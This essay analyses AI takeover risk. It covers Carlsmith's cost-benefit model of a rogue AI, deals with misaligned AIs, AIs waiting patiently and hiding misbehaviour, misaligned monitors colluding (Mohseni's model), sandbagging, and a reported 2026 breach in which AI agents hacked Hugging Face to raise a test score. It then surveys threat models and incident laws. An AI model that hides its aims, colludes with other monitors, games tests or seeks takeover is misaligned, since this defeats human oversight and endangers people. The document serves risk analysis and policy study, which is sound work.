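The simple model leaves out many reasons to hesitate. In an essay on when AIs would go rogue, meaning seek power in ways nobody intended, Carlsmith compares an AI's best rogue option with its best alternative. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live on the run. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money if she has to live that way, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad failure would be, and how happy she is in her job.

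Let F be how bad a failed takeover would be for an AI, I how much it dislikes the acts involved, and S the value of carrying on with its ordinary work. Treating I as a fixed cost, an attempt pays when

pV − (1 − p)F − I > S

If V is still 1,000, and F, I and S are 300, 100 and 200, the AI needs a chance of success above 46%. If F, I and S were all zero, any chance of success would be enough, unless the AI expected a better one later.

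Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk focuses on a system that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Success is then almost certain, so the AI can ignore the cost of failure. It can also look for a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Its choice then depends only on whether V is greater than S, and even a weak form of instrumental convergence could make it so. If takeover is not that easy, the details matter, and he thinks most writing about the danger, including some of his own, neglects them.

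He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have this kind of advantage if progress were extremely fast. He doesn't think this is obvious, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist and could help restrain it, though they might also go rogue, separately or together. On the present path, he expects human control to end up depending on AIs not seeking power, or on people managing to block them.

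A commenter under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that even if a takeover became easy, it might not be worth attempting, because its advantage over a compromise may shrink too. Another reader of the essay expects AIs in that position to choose plans that look harmless but strengthen their position. That seems a strong reply, since an AI could accept a compromise and still quietly work to gain an advantage.

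### Paying an AI not to rebel

In Carlsmith's terms, people could make a takeover attempt less attractive by raising S. Redwood Research proposes doing this by making deals with misaligned AIs that are still too weak to take over. A company would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research and report the security holes it knew about. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check that the AI had kept its promises.

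Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes deals with AI as a third line of defence, for when training and monitoring have both failed. A weak AI might well be interested in a deal because its alternatives are poor. More capable models will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals. A future model might reward it for its help, but the weak AI can't negotiate with a model that doesn't exist yet.

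The more likely a takeover is to succeed, the more people have to promise the AI in a deal. If ruling the world is worth V = 1,000 to the AI, and nothing else counts against an attempt, an AI with a 1% chance of takeover gives up an expected value of 10 by accepting a deal. If it also thinks there is only a 20% chance that people will keep their promise, they have to promise something worth 50. With a 50% chance of takeover and the same doubts, they would have to promise 2,500, which is more than the AI would get from ruling the world.

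This arithmetic assumes that the AI values resources in proportion to their amount. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training AIs to prefer a guaranteed amount of resources to a gamble. For example, an AI that valued resources by their square root would accept a guaranteed quarter of everything instead of an even chance of having it all. Other AIs might want something that takes few resources to provide, or not care much about sole control. They would be much easier to satisfy, although a company couldn't be sure which kind of AI it had.

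Trust is a harder problem. The law doesn't treat AIs as persons, so an AI couldn't sue a company that broke its word. Researchers also train models to believe falsehoods, so a model has reason to suspect that an offer is a test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that people should limit such lies if they want AIs to believe their promises. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that the parties can complete and verify soon, so that less depends on promises. Such deals seem like the sensible place to start, though they exclude the most valuable thing an AI could offer, which is to refrain from attempting a takeover years later.

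### Thousands of copies that may not share a plan

So far this section has treated the AI as a single agent that sticks to its plan, but real systems run as thousands of copies, which may want different things or forget what an earlier copy decided. One of Carlsmith's conditions for an AI going rogue is that its later behaviour is consistent enough to carry out the plan it chooses now. He suggests counting each running copy as a separate AI, then asking how easily the copies can coordinate and whether they want the same thing.

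Redwood Research worries that an AI could be "fragmented", scheming in some situations and only trying to get high scores in others. A deal that addresses the scheming might then have no effect on the score-seeking. Other models might offer a deal even though they had never sabotaged anything. Redwood suggests paying only AIs that were scheming and are able to help.

Inconsistency would also make it harder for an AI to wait. Suppose 10,000 copies are meant to behave well until a takeover is possible, but one in a thousand steals anyway, and each theft has a 3% chance of exposing them all. The chance of exposure is then about 26%. The events of 2026 look more like this than like patient planning, since copies of the same model disagreed about whether to join the attack on Hugging Face.

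This is a good objection to applying the choice model to current systems, and it gives more reason to expect some visible harm before a takeover. It will probably weaken as developers train agents for longer projects, which require more consistency.

### What a year without incidents would show

If strong AIs wait for a better opportunity, an absence of small harms could mean either that AIs are safe or that they are waiting. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* gives the example of AIs that embezzle money. Their developers discover some of the thefts, train the models against stealing and withdraw the worst offenders. Thefts become rarer, but the training may have taught the AIs to avoid only the thefts that people notice, and the AIs that hide best stay in use.

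Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a 50% chance that a system is aligned, 25% that it is misaligned and rash, and 25% that it is misaligned and patient. Suppose also that the chance of a year without visible harm is 99% if the system is aligned, 20% if it is rash and 97% if it is patient. After such a year, the chance that the system is aligned rises to 63% and the chance that it is rash falls to 6%, but the chance that it is patient, which is the most dangerous possibility, rises to 31%.

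Much depends on how likely an AI is to be patient in the first place. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considered a model somewhat better than humans, trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks. His rough guess was a chance of about 25% that it would perform well in training largely to gain power later.

Mohseni describes how quickly such systems might spread. In that model, aligned AIs spend a share x of their resources on people, while misaligned ones keep it. Monitors detect a misaligned AI with probability q and take away a share σ of its resources. Misaligned AIs spread if

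σq < x

If x is 5% and monitors take 40%, they have to detect at least one misaligned AI in eight. The danger grows if the monitors are themselves AIs drawn from the same population, because misaligned monitors don't report other misaligned AIs. If monitors would detect 20% when all of them were aligned, misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than 37.5% of the population and take over if they make up more. An early fall in reported incidents would be reassuring only if people had an independent check on the monitors.

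Testing capability directly doesn't fully solve this either, since Mohseni finds that a capable AI can gain by appearing less capable.

### Whether people act on warnings

A "warning shot" is an incident alarming enough to make people take AI risk more seriously. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence wouldn't provide one, because it wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any earlier disaster would come from a weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next attack.

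The page also points out that governments didn't ban the riskiest research on viruses after COVID-19, although a laboratory leak was a possible cause. Soares had drawn a similar lesson in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. One reader commented that COVID-19 is only one example, since governments can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another. Another commenter under Soares's essay replied that governments have sometimes acted strongly after a shock. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* goes further and predicts a near shutdown of AI research if the media could clearly blame a large technology company's AI laboratory for millions of deaths.

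The breach of Hugging Face was a small test of all of them. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July 2026. Two days later, a bill to let the government restrict or shut down risky models was before the House of Representatives, as Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). Financial Express' *AI kill switch coming soon?* says the power would go to the Department of Homeland Security, for cases where a model did something dangerous that its developer hadn't intended. A Democrat and a Republican sponsored the bill.

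Dozens of public interest groups and academics then asked Congress to investigate, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. On 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that week added to the pressure. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that Bernie Sanders also wanted to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

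By the end of September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit and the Senate had held a hearing on "rogue AI". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead. Ten weeks after the disclosure, Congress had introduced bills and opened inquiries but had passed no new law.

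That is more than nothing, and ten weeks is a short time for Congress, but its record gives little reason to expect much more. In 2024, a bipartisan group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, and Congress has done little to follow up, according to Scripps News.

The breach also had only some of the features of an effective warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that people respond best to events that are sudden, unexpected, visceral and clearly the work of AI. The breach was sudden, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", as Branch notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026). Most people had no reason to feel it that way, because nobody died and their own services kept working. The response is therefore decent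 evidence of how Congress treats a moderately alarming incident, but we can infer little from it about what Congress would do after a disaster.

Several politicians used the breach to support plans they already had. One of the kill switch bill's sponsors had proposed a law on reporting AI incidents the month before. This supports the view in *If Anyone Builds It* that warnings help most when someone has already prepared a response.

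The response to a small harm also affects whether an AI would cause one. In the model at the start, discovery ended the AI's plans. If discovery led only to some retraining that halved its prospects, stealing would be the better choice for an AI with up to a 13% chance of takeover, instead of 6.7%. A mild response would therefore lead to more thefts and more warnings. A strict response would deter weak systems but give stronger ones more reason to hide, so it would need to come with better monitoring.

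## How threat models, laws and company policies count the smaller harms

How strictly people respond to a robbery or a blackout depends partly on whether they agreed beforehand that it would count. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and with what capabilities. Several well-known threat models describe how the failure of a power grid or bank could lead to something much worse. Lawmakers and AI companies have mostly set thresholds in deaths or dollars instead, and these thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

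### Where a blackout leads

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, in which an extremely powerful AI abruptly kills or permanently cripples humanity, with "accumulative" ones. The accumulative kind doesn't require a superintelligence. Smaller harms weaken society for years until a fairly modest shock makes it collapse permanently.

Her example is a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading has made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the markets, which leads to riots. Governments busy with their own crises can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

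The story ends with a collapse that may be irreversible but falls short of extinction. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains why the damage would spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

The argument depends on damage outpacing repair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society starts with 100 points of capacity to cope, loses 10 in each shock and recovers 8 before the next. After 40 shocks it has 20 points left, and a blackout might then cause it to collapse. If it recovers all 10 each time, shocks of that size never wear it down.

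Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario because feedback in it only makes matters worse, whereas people who see a danger often organise against it. The criticism is fair, though her diagram does allow for partial recoveries. But Jedlička also expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval of its own, perhaps before the technology arrives. He gives the old example of a bank that fails because its customers wrongly believe it is failing. By the same logic, an attack that barely damaged a bank could still start a run on it.

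In Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a cyberattack matters mainly because of what it could let AI systems do. Christiano imagines a world that has handed much of its business, policing and defence to AI. Some systems seek influence and behave well because good behaviour gets them more of it. A few fail early and visibly. For example, an automated company might "take the money and run". People correct these failures, and if they do it well, they may never see a medium-sized one.

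Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could start a chain of failures that ends human control.

It makes no difference who launches that attack. A gang that blacked out a region for ransom could unknowingly give the AI systems their opening. A theft by an AI, however, would be an early warning, and might even help if people acted on it. Christiano's story ends with humans losing control, but he leaves open how many people die. A commenter on the essay thinks this has misled readers into imagining a bloodless outcome, when AI systems in that position would control the armies.

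*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power to AI without any attack. Economies and governments serve people partly because they can't run without them. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did the work, most people would lose their main source of income. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to please voters, as some oil-funded governments already do. Automating the police would also remove officers who might refuse orders.

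AI businesses could then outbid people for land and energy, and companies might stop maintaining the infrastructure that people need to survive. Households could go without electricity even while power stations were working. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction without anyone hacking a power grid or robbing a bank.

Jedlička's criticism applies here too, since people would have years to notice and would start out with votes and money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a remedy in one area can weaken people in another. If the state replaced lost wages with benefits, for instance, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. This is a good reason to think resistance might fail, but it doesn't show that it would.

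*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers events involving AI that kill all or almost all humans, so it includes some that fall short of extinction. It classifies them by who intended the killing: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals or an AI. It illustrates each category with a story.

A cyberattack against a government leads to mass death only in the story about institutions. In that story, a robotics company attacks its own government's computers to distract officials from an earlier offence. The government traces the attack and sends in the military, robotics companies elsewhere take up arms, and one of them releases a pathogen that kills most people. In the story about an AI, the system takes over the internet and wins a war with the help of human allies. It kills the survivors only after it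 has built a robot economy that doesn't need them.

Critch and Tsimerman classify extinction scenarios by intent to kill, which is narrower than intent to harm. They would classify it as unintentional killing if extortionists shut down a power grid for money and the resulting chaos killed everyone.

In all of these accounts, human extinction requires war, hunger, a pathogen or hostile machines, because a failed grid or bank doesn't kill everyone by itself. Each account is only as convincing as its explanation of how one of these would kill the last survivors.

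### Who is likelier to attack

Human attackers are the more immediate threat to banks and power grids. They already have motives, such as money or war, and an AI doesn't have to be misaligned to help them. A person directed the AI that broke into the Monterrey water utility's office network, and people caused the blackouts in Ukraine and stole from Bangladesh Bank and Bybit.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can also attack a company without anyone telling them to. But those agents broke in to get a better score on a test, and a bank's money would not have helped them do that. An AI with larger plans would often have good reason not to rob a bank, because the theft might expose it.

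The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) goes further in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He thinks misuse by people is a much higher risk than extermination by AI. He believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight back with comparable AIs. The first belief is weak if Bostrom is right that greater intelligence doesn't make a system kinder. The second depends on people having those AIs in time and on the AIs staying loyal.

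His ranking may still be right for the next few years. But misuse isn't necessarily the larger danger overall, because most criminals and governments want a functioning world afterwards.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it.

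*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure "more than 50 people", or destroy, damage or take property worth over $1 billion. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

Size alone isn't enough. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

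- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 therefore covers a bank robbery that an AI commits on its own initiative, but probably not one that a gang commits with an AI's help. If a criminal chose the target and left everything else to the AI, a court would have to decide whether choosing the target counted as meaningful oversight. California could also argue that a model had evaded its developer's control if it broke the developer's rules to help a criminal.

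Developers have 15 days to report harm from such an incident, or 24 hours if they find that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also report any loss of control that causes a death or injury. So a company would have to report an escaped AI that injured one person, but might not have to report a blackout that killed 200 people if a human had directed the AI throughout.

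SB 53's threshold also applies to a "single incident", so twenty unrelated thefts of $100 million each would not reach it, despite costing $2 billion in total. This makes the law poorly suited to the slow build-up that Kasirzadeh describes. The disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear might never produce an incident to report. A week-long payment outage could do enormous economic damage, but much of that damage might not count as loss of property if everybody's money was still there at the end.

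The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and almost certainly did far less than $1 billion of damage. Another clause might still cover a similar incident. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception, so it's debatable whether the clause would apply.

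New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed it with thresholds of 100 people or $1 billion, but amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's wording, including its threshold of 50 people. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks, including large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. The code sets no minimum death toll or financial loss for the incidents they must report. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to property. The duty to report applies if the model contributed to the incident directly or indirectly, whether it acted alone or on someone's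 orders.

AI companies set their figures much higher. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, used similar figures as examples of a catastrophe. The version adopted in February 2026 relies mainly on thresholds for what a model can do, including help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the AI itself and automated AI research. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate document written to comply with SB 53. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, set the threshold for cyberattacks at additional harm on a severe scale, without a number of deaths or dollars.

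All three companies also consider harm that an AI might cause on its own initiative. They use their thresholds to decide which abilities to look for in a model, so safeguards can apply before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity because of what it could do in tests.

Two hypothetical cases show how much the rules differ. One is a $1.5 billion theft, about the size of the Bybit theft, in which no one dies. The other is a three-day regional blackout that kills 200 people, slightly fewer than the Texas storm did. In both cases, a model covered by the rules made a material contribution.

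| Rule | $1.5 billion theft, no deaths | Three-day blackout, 200 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Counts if the AI acted without meaningful oversight or evaded control; probably not if a person directed it | The same; the developer may have only 24 hours to report it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California, with 72 hours to report | Much as in California, with 72 hours to report |
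| EU code of practice | Report within 15 days, whoever directed the AI | Report within two days, whoever directed the AI |
| OpenAI's definition of severe harm | Far too small | Too few deaths, and probably too little damage |
| Anthropic's 2023 examples | Far too small | Too few deaths, and probably too little damage |
| Google DeepMind's cyber threshold | No figure to compare | No figure to compare |

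The blackout's death toll is four times California's threshold, but at most a tenth of OpenAI's. The Texas storm cost $80–130 billion, so even a blackout that expensive might not reach "hundreds of billions". A model that could black out a region would very likely have attracted attention already by passing a company's threshold for dangerous cyber abilities. But a company could suffer either event and still describe it, by its own definition, as less than severe.

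The laws protect against the smaller harms much better than against extinction, because they rely on someone being able to report the harm. A company can report a theft after 15 days and fix what went wrong, but a report is no use after a successful takeover. The parts of SB 53 that are useful against a takeover are the published assessments and the duty to report deception, because both can apply before anyone has died.

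### Whether security for banks and grids also guards against extinction

Some researchers have long suspected that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already happening. Others reply that those harms are smaller. In an interview that Kasirzadeh cites, Hinton said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of the industry, were not "existentially serious" in the way his were. Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to treat extinction separately from the smaller harms, because they may add up to it. She wants researchers to give equal attention to how this could happen. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, along with separate monitors for each sector that share their findings.

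Public attention moved towards extinction in September 2026. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research poll, with about 2,300 responses, in which 64% thought advanced AI was likely to eventually threaten humanity's survival. A think tank has accused the firm of asking leading questions in its AI polls, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with about 10,800 people to test whether more concern about extinction means less concern about other harms. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from other harms. The experiments didn't test whether funders and engineers, who have limited money and time, neglect power grids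 because they are thinking about superintelligence.

Work on extinction and work on smaller harms both increased in 2026. While newspapers argued about extinction, central banks were preparing for attacks on many firms at once, and American agencies were warning utilities about AI-written hacking tools. The same AI models had raised alarm about both extinction and these smaller harms. Power grids might have received even more attention without the concern about extinction, but there is little sign that anyone stopped working to protect them.

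Separate backup computers help a bank no matter who attacks it, and spare transformers and staff who can work by hand help a power grid in the same way. If Christiano or Kasirzadeh is right, these measures might also stop an ordinary attack from setting off irreversible harm. They would not stop an AI that left the grid alone until it had taken over, or keep people from slowly losing their economic influence.

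Storing AI models securely also helps with both problems, since it makes the models harder for criminals to steal and for a misaligned model to copy elsewhere. Closely monitoring AI agents can catch both people who use them for attacks and agents that start attacks themselves.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that people can carry out a plan with an AI only if it reliably does what they want. An alignment technique that makes a model more obedient may therefore reduce the danger from the model's own goals while making it more useful to an attacker. They think this is plausibly true of many current techniques, but see no reason in principle why it should be true of every form of alignment. A model that refused to help with attacks, and that users couldn't trick into helping, would be both safer and harder to misuse.

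They think misuse of an AI far more capable than any human could be as serious as a takeover, since whoever controlled it might be able to rule everyone else. They recommend making models robust against manipulation, restricting what even a misaligned model could do, and above all good governance. Critics who worry mainly about criminals and those who worry mainly about extinction could support all these measures.

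People already attack banks and power grids, so governments don't need to settle the argument about extinction before protecting them. But even with excellent protection, governments would still have to decide whether to allow AI systems that could take over without attacking either.
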